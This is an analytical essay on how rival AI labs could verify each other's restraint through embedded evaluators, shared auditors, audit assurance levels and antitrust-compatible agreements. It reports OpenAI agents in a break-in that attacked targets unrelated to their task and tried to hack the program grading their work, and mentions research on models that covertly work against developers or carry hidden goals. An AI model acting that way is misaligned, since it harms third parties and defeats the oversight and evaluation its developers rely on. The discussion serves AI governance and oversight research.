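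The METR team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's six would have to read risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests, and Krell expects something would go unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking one promise about one model would take much less work, and six people with good access might manage it.

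### What METR could say about Anthropic's progress

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A competitor would want to know this because the speedup depends on how Anthropic's staff use the company's best models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This was considerably broader than the categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

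This resembles the third-party arrangement that Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control, which works best when the third party's conclusion is a plain yes or no. Here, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. A rival without access to the evidence can't form its own opinion of it.

Even so, METR's access led to a useful correction. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), says the unredacted version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would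 have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its estimate, so a rival would have had trouble challenging it without someone inside the company.

### SecureBio, Accenture and the question of money

Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest level of access and needs permission to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

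In September Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. At the time, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended.

Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). This partnership looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the evaluators' letter would rule out. Even if Faculty does honest work, a competitor would have good reason to discount a favourable report from a firm that helps sell Claude.

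METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

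### Six days inside OpenAI

METR had experienced some of this pressure before the September pledges. In August it published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had conducted the investigation at OpenAI.

OpenAI at first planned to give the researchers two days on site, but they eventually made three visits totalling six days. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

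The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this criticism comes from the investigators themselves.

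OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, which is evidence for Chowdhury's concern.

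The report nevertheless influenced a competitor. Amodei links to it in his September essay, where he says OpenAI's agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. He gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. Rivals can evidently take the findings of an inside investigation seriously, at least when everybody already knows the incident happened.

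The investigation took three people six days on site, or 18 person-days, which also gives a rough idea of how much work such inquiries take. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If each incident took 18 person-days to investigate, a team of six would need 240 working days, or nearly a year. Most of the incidents were presumably much smaller, but secret use of a model might not look like an incident.

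### Three dismissals and four pilots

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

The researchers have accused the company of retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for something Altman had already promised. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

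Their criticism of the evaluation programme doesn't establish whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. If they disclosed something they should have protected, a company about to admit more outsiders would have reason to act. But Mowshowitz points out that the dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

OpenAI presented its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their work with that of Anthropic's evaluators.

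| Evaluator | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests and attacks on safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports, after redaction |
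| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how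 these limits affected its work and can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. Its six-week pilot was due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and covers the computing, but does not pay Transluce. The evaluators will see a handful of models and their private reasoning. At least one of these models exists only inside OpenAI. The evaluators can ask for more access and will publish what they requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

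Goodfire is the least like an independent inspector. It studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's use. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show what employees are really using a model for. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilots improve on testing a model just before its release, but they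 fall well short of what Altman promised.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators, although all three signed the White House accord. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, and that much of the testing there and at other developers remains in-house. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have far more to build on than one that also included Google, Meta and xAI.

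### What the evaluators could tell a rival

If OpenAI wanted to know whether Anthropic's staff had stopped using a particular model for research, METR's team at Anthropic could probably find out, because its access is similar to that of the people who assess the company's internal risks. Amodei also writes in his essay that evaluators should verify commitments. If Anthropic publicly promised not to use the model, METR could decide to investigate, and Anthropic could not veto the result. But METR's announced task is to assess risks, incidents and practices, and its published terms do not require it to confirm that a named model is not being used.

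Anthropic would have more trouble learning the same about OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will come closest, because it will study models during internal use. But it will check whether those models tried to subvert their developer, so a well-behaved model that OpenAI had promised to withhold would pass. Transluce may examine an internal-only model but cannot publish anything about it, so its public report will omit the kind of model that worries a competitor.

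Evaluators can also examine only the systems they know about. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, but METR had to rely largely on each developer to identify them. No published arrangement lets evaluators count a developer's chips or inspect every cluster it owns or rents. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so it could be accurate even if staff were using a forbidden model elsewhere.

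The published terms do not provide for prompt reports to competitors either. The unredacted version of Transluce's findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and rivals will get the public version later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would help a company that had broken an agreement. If a breach began on the first day of Apollo's four-month pilot and was disclosed only at the end, AI models could by then handle tasks twice as long, by Anthropic's estimate.

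A rival might learn something sooner if an arrangement with evaluators collapsed. Anthropic has promised ongoing access, so METR's sudden departure would be a warning, like the expulsion of weapons inspectors. Evaluators leaving OpenAI would be a weaker signal, because its pilots are shorter and evaluators are supposed to leave when the pilots end.

The question that evaluators ask may matter as much as their access. Return to the developer that sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. Evaluators who assess only overall risk might give a favourable report to 90% of companies that keep their promise and 80% of those that break it, since secret use can be perfectly careful. After a favourable report, the estimate falls only to

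$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.9}\approx18\%.$$

If the same evaluators searched usage records for that model, they might clear 95% of honest companies and 10% of cheats. A favourable report would then reduce the estimated chance that a company is cheating to about 3%.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by a developer and report the results publicly. A developer could add the claim that its staff do not use a certain model for research. It would then have to give the evaluators its usage records and a full list of its clusters, and let them announce a breach within days. Its rival would still have to trust evaluators the developer had chosen.

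## Could one auditor report to all the rivals?

Rivals could appoint a shared auditor instead of each picking its own evaluators. This independent body would inspect all of them and tell each one whether the others are keeping the agreement.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
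2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test it failed.

During a pause, developers would also stop releasing the failed model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. The list doesn't explicitly include a ban on internal deployment. Isolating the model would limit what staff could do with it, but a rival worried about secret research would want a clear ban.

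Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells other developers | Who checks the pause | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The developer | The other developers | The developers together |
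| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They think the law should eventually require pauses, but consider a shared auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what is realistic. Each developer would sign a contract with the same auditor, allowing it to test all the developer's frontier models and tell the other developers about any failure. The developer would promise to pause when its own model or a competitor's failed, and to resume only with the auditor's permission. The auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, and its access would also help it check that developers had paused.

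This would give the auditor a lot of power, since a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would accept the arrangement unless they trusted the auditor, considered the tests objective and saw their main competitors join. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company's arrangement requires it to report to the other.

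The scheme also gives developers a reason to manipulate the tests. A company could trigger a pause to protect its lead or to catch up with its rivals. A narrower agreement would avoid this by restricting only the company whose model failed.

### A 90-day agreement between two companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, agree that if a model fails a named test, its developer will not use it in products or in-house for 90 days. A model might fail if it can complete a month-long AI research project without help. The developer may still test the model for safety and repair it, but only on a designated cluster. The companies must test each model within a week of training it, because otherwise they could avoid a failure by never running the test.

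The auditor inspects four things at each company:

| What the auditor inspects | What it is looking for | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model register, with a hash of each model's weights and its test result | Models that the company has not tested, or that are off limits | Leave a model out |
| Access logs | Anyone using a failed model during the 90 days | Label research as safety testing |
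| Computing inventory | Chip-hours that the recorded jobs do not explain | Use so few chips that accounting errors hide them |
| Staff interviews | Models or clusters missing from the records | Tell only a few people |

The register has to cover much more than the company's main products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers keep many versions of their models, including research models and previews for partners. An auditor could correctly clear the best-known version and miss a more dangerous one.

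Every month, Birch receives a certificate like this:

> Company: Alder. Period: 1–31 March. Issued: 10 April. Finding: compliant. Confidence: high.

The finding can also be "not compliant" or "unable to determine". The companies agree in advance what "high" confidence means, for example that the auditor's checks would clear no more than 15% of companies that broke the rule. With some invented numbers, and the same initial 20% suspicion as in earlier examples, the three findings would have these effects:

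| Finding | Chance if Alder is honest | Chance if Alder is cheating | Birch's new estimate that Alder is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 15% | 4% |
| Unable to determine | 9% | 35% | 49% |
| Not compliant | 1% | 50% | 93% |

An auditor's finding of "unable to determine" more than doubles Birch's suspicion, because a company that is cheating has good reason to obstruct the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

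Birch still shouldn't treat every unclear finding as a breach. If it did, it would wrongly accuse an honest Alder one month in ten. In the earlier repeated game, half that rate of false accusations made the agreement fail when a cheat kept a large lead. A second inspection within two weeks would be a better response.

### What a one-word finding can reveal

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that rivals could always agree to inspections that revealed only compliance. But even a one-word finding can reveal more if the auditor issues it carelessly.

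Suppose Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder has a model that would fail the test. If the auditor issues certificates only while a model is under restriction, Birch will learn from the first one that Alder has a model capable of a month of independent research. If the restriction began on 1 March, Birch also knows that Alder can start using the model on 30 May. Birch might respond by speeding up its own work.

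The auditor can prevent this by issuing a certificate for each company on the 10th of every month, whether or not a model has failed. "Compliant" should mean either that no model failed or that one failed and nobody misused it. If both cases are equally likely to produce that certificate, Birch's estimate stays at 10%. The auditor's visits should also follow a regular pattern, since employees might notice extra inspectors and talk.

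The confidence level can also reveal information. If the auditor reports "moderate" instead of "high" in 30% of months when Alder has a restricted model and 10% of other months, a "moderate" certificate raises Birch's estimate of the chance that Alder has one from 10% to 25%. To avoid this, the companies could fix the required confidence level in advance, and the auditor could report "unable to determine" whenever it couldn't reach that level. Birch might still learn something from that finding, but it should be rarer.

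Fixed reporting dates delay the discovery of cheating. If Alder started cheating on 1 March, Birch would not find out until 10 April. At the pace Anthropic estimates, AI models could by then handle tasks about 1.25 times as long as on 1 March. The auditor could instead report breaches immediately and everything else on schedule. An early report would probably reveal that Alder had a restricted model, so the auditor should first give Alder a day or two to correct any mistake.

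Coordinated pausing cannot keep a failure secret in this way, because the other developers have to stop too. They also need to know which models count as similar, and telling them could reveal something about the failed model's size or design.

Secrets could also leak through the auditor's staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, such as "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. The auditor could send separate teams to Alder and Birch, and make them leave their notes on each company's premises. Taking away as little as possible would be safer because, as Alaga and Schuett point out, auditors probably can't defend themselves against hackers as well as large developers can.

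### How thorough would the audit have to be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how far people can rely on an audit. They made these estimates in January 2026:

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks, with access to one system and a few internal documents | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
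| AAL-2 | Months, with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise visits and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

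The dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment, and the costs are very uncertain. Still, several million dollars a year would be less than 0.2% of the total for a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years. Finding enough skilled auditors and persuading companies to let them in look like bigger obstacles.

A distrustful rival could not rely on AAL-1 or AAL-2, because even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An auditor working at AAL-3 could detect large undisclosed training runs if it had good computing records. But Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

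Alder and Birch have also banned in-house use, which is harder to detect. Of the four levels, only AAL-4 is meant to detect even relatively small hidden inference jobs, such as the research agents in the earlier example. Birch would therefore need AAL-4 to be confident that Alder was complying with the whole agreement. AAL-3 might still deter cheating, especially if employees were willing to report it.

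In January 2026, the best outside assessments reached only AAL-1. METR's team at Anthropic now seems close to AAL-2, but AAL-3 requires a full account of computing, which no published arrangement includes.

### Could the agreement break competition law?

Alder and Birch are competitors agreeing to hold back products, which may be illegal even if they do it for safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually treat price fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", which means they don't consider justifications.

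Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output. He also points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic, but a company could spend years in court before learning whether they are.

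Alder and Birch could each sign a contract with the auditor instead of with each other. Felstead considers this design more defensible than a direct pact, but not safe, because under coordinated pausing one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. In the 90-day agreement, a failure restricts only the company that owns the model, which should help. But if Alder signs only because Birch does, a court might still find that they had agreed through the auditor.

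Recent cases about pricing software offer a rough comparison. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Keeping the auditor's teams separate would therefore be sensible, though the auditor would still have to tell Birch something about Alder that isn't public.

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from an agreement to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But the second agreement would not oblige any company to withhold a model.

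Companies can face a lawsuit without signing a formal pact. By 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim does not establish that any agreement existed. Private plaintiffs can seek triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

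European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, carmakers that worked together on emissions technology paid about $1 billion in fines for agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agree on minimum safety standards should therefore leave each company free to exceed them.

### What governments have offered so far

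Existing American antitrust exemptions would help with some safety work but not with the main promise between Alder and Birch. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2015 law that exempts companies sharing information about cyber threats. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk.

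In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on new ones, but the agencies do not appear to have published them by early December.

In September Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could get a meeting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also reports that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. Companies can already ask the department for a business review letter, which explains how it would apply the law to a particular plan. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but it cannot stop private lawsuits.

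Developers have asked for more protection from antitrust law. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters to Alder and Birch because a waiver for developing safety standards might not cover an agreement to withhold models.

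FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use it to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request a ruse. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence policy bill. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

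Felstead points out that most of the problem would disappear if a law required developers to stop when their models crossed a threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that moves in this direction.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. A model that merely failed Alder and Birch's research test would probably not qualify, so the companies would still need their own agreement.

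### Is the legal risk overstated?

Some antitrust specialists think so. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. Clubic reports that he would defend them as "ancillary restraints", restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

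The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition.

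The optimists are probably right about joint testing and sharing information about vulnerabilities, but their case for a promise to hold back products is weaker. Kanter also says that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, so Alder and Birch can take little reassurance from his comments.

A safer design might avoid an agreement between the companies. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make independent commitments without discussing them. Alder could publish its own 90-day rule, hire an auditor and let the auditor publish its certificates. Birch and the public would then learn at the same time whether Alder was complying. But Alder could change its rule whenever it liked, so it should promise plenty of notice before any change. And if Birch adopted the same test, dates and auditor, a plaintiff might still argue that the two companies had coordinated.

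### Who should choose, pay and sue the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's funding must come from someone other than the companies it audits. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Anthropic's draft bill is less strict, since it lets developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

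If no government or foundation will pay, Alder and Birch could put equal sums into an independent fund for three years and agree that neither can dismiss the auditor alone. Alternatively, each could pay the auditor to inspect the other. That would encourage thorough inspections but also give the auditor a reason to please a competitor that might welcome false accusations or stolen secrets.

The companies must also decide what happens if a certificate is wrong. A false "compliant" finding could cost Birch a lead worth billions of dollars, far more than a small nonprofit could pay. If the auditor faced unlimited liability, it would probably answer "unable to determine" whenever it had any doubt. A fairer contract would make the auditor liable for skipping agreed checks, hiding a conflict of interest or leaking secrets, but not for an honest mistake after a careful inspection.

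Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice. They also want an official body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. An auditor would have to take that threat seriously, because losing accreditation could put it out of business. No contract could protect an auditor from competition authorities, as AC Treuhand's fine in the organic peroxides case illustrates.

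Relying on a single auditor is risky, even with a well-drafted contract. If its test misses a dangerous ability, it will do so at both companies, and a hacker who broke into the auditor's systems might steal secrets from both. Alaga and Schuett consider using several auditors, which could help find more kinds of problems, but the auditors might disagree about what counts as a failure.

Two auditors working independently, each with the error rates in the earlier table, would both clear a cheating company only about 2% of the time, compared with 15% for one auditor. But they would both clear an honest company only 81% of the time, so Alder and Birch would have to investigate more unclear findings. If both auditors relied on the same incomplete list of models, the second would add very little.

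## Does confidential internal deployment make mutual restraint unverifiable?

An auditor's hardest job would be to check on a model that a company runs only for its own staff. Some people conclude that rivals can never verify each other's restraint. Their argument goes like this:

1. A company that keeps a model from its customers can still gain a large advantage by using it for research.
2. This use leaves few traces outside the company.
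3. The company decides who may see the traces inside.
4. Its rivals know all this.
5. Each company therefore expects the others to cheat, and nobody holds back.

The strength of the argument depends on the rule the companies have agreed to and how much a company would gain by breaking it.

### How much does a withheld model help its owner?

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models lead. The estimate was under 1% in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias in them would affect the result. Outsiders can't reproduce the estimate without Anthropic's records.

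The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude mostly leads the easier projects, the company may gain little time. In May, the writer Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

METR's assessment in November found a larger effect. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

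That estimate could easily be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Still, the result surprised some specialists. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

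Anthropic's employees report much bigger gains, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

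Even if the employees are right, the company as a whole speeds up less than they do, because some work has to wait for experiments to finish or for scarce chips. Suppose that AI can speed up half of the work and makes that half $s$ times as fast. The whole then goes

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/s}$$

times as fast. That is 1.71 when $s$ is 6, and 1.85 when $s$ is 12. Doubling the employees' productivity makes the company only 8% faster.

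A company that uses a model it promised to withhold gains only that model's advantage over the best one it is still allowed to use. The table uses invented assumptions to show how much a company could gain by cheating for 90 days while its rival complies. Speeds are multiples of the speed without AI.

| Situation | Speed of the honest company | Speed of the cheat | Lead gained in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
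| The withheld model speeds up the same half of the work as the older, permitted one | 1.71 | 1.85 | 7 days |
| The withheld model speeds up 80% of the work | 1.71 | 3.75 | 107 days |
| The agreement bans all AI models from research, and the cheat uses one that speeds up half the work | 1 | 1.85 | 76 days |

A developer that cheats therefore gains a large advantage if its new model can take over work that the older one could not do. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, but that there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If that happens, secret use will become much more valuable. Mowshowitz quotes a later extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is nearly fully automated by the end of that year, but the extrapolation rests on only a few months of data.

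### What outsiders notice

The same investigation showed that rivals can remain unaware of a finished model for months. METR revealed that Anthropic had three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July and the other two by October, The Indian Express reports. Outsiders learned this on 5 November, more than three months after Anthropic finished Model 2.

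A rival that tested only Anthropic's products might not have noticed the acceleration either. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, warned that a developer could use its best models to automate AI research, use the results to build better models, and repeat the process without the public or the government noticing. Apollo worried that a model with hidden goals might influence its successors, and that one company might gain enormous power. It recommended that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, set up a body to oversee that use, and share some information with governments.

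Those recommendations would also help with verification, because an inspector could compare the usage logs with a list of permitted users and uses. Without such a list, an inspector who found an engineer using a powerful model couldn't tell whether that use was permitted.

Secret internal use eventually produces evidence, because the better research it enables should lead to better products. But a company that has also stopped releasing models can delay that evidence for as long as it likes.

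### Who controls the records?

In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing and then resuming the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks. Competitors had to trust OpenAI about when the pause began, whether anybody kept using the model, and what had changed before deployment resumed. They could have checked the first two points against usage logs, but OpenAI held those logs.

Anthropic's recent delay was similar. The company had planned to begin pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, for its next model in November. In late October it disclosed in its share prospectus that it had postponed a pretraining run by more than a month to protect model weights from theft, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January at the earliest, at least six weeks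 late. He said no safety incident had caused the delay.

Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as "heroic moral restraint". Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or was just late. They don't need to know this to check compliance with a rule against starting a training run, because a company complies whether it holds off out of caution or because its engineers are late. Its motive matters more when a rival tries to predict whether it will wait again.

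The prospectus is also useful evidence because a company that misleads investors in one risks expensive lawsuits, so rivals have more reason to believe it than a blog post. However, Anthropic chose what to disclose about its training schedule, and a prospectus doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

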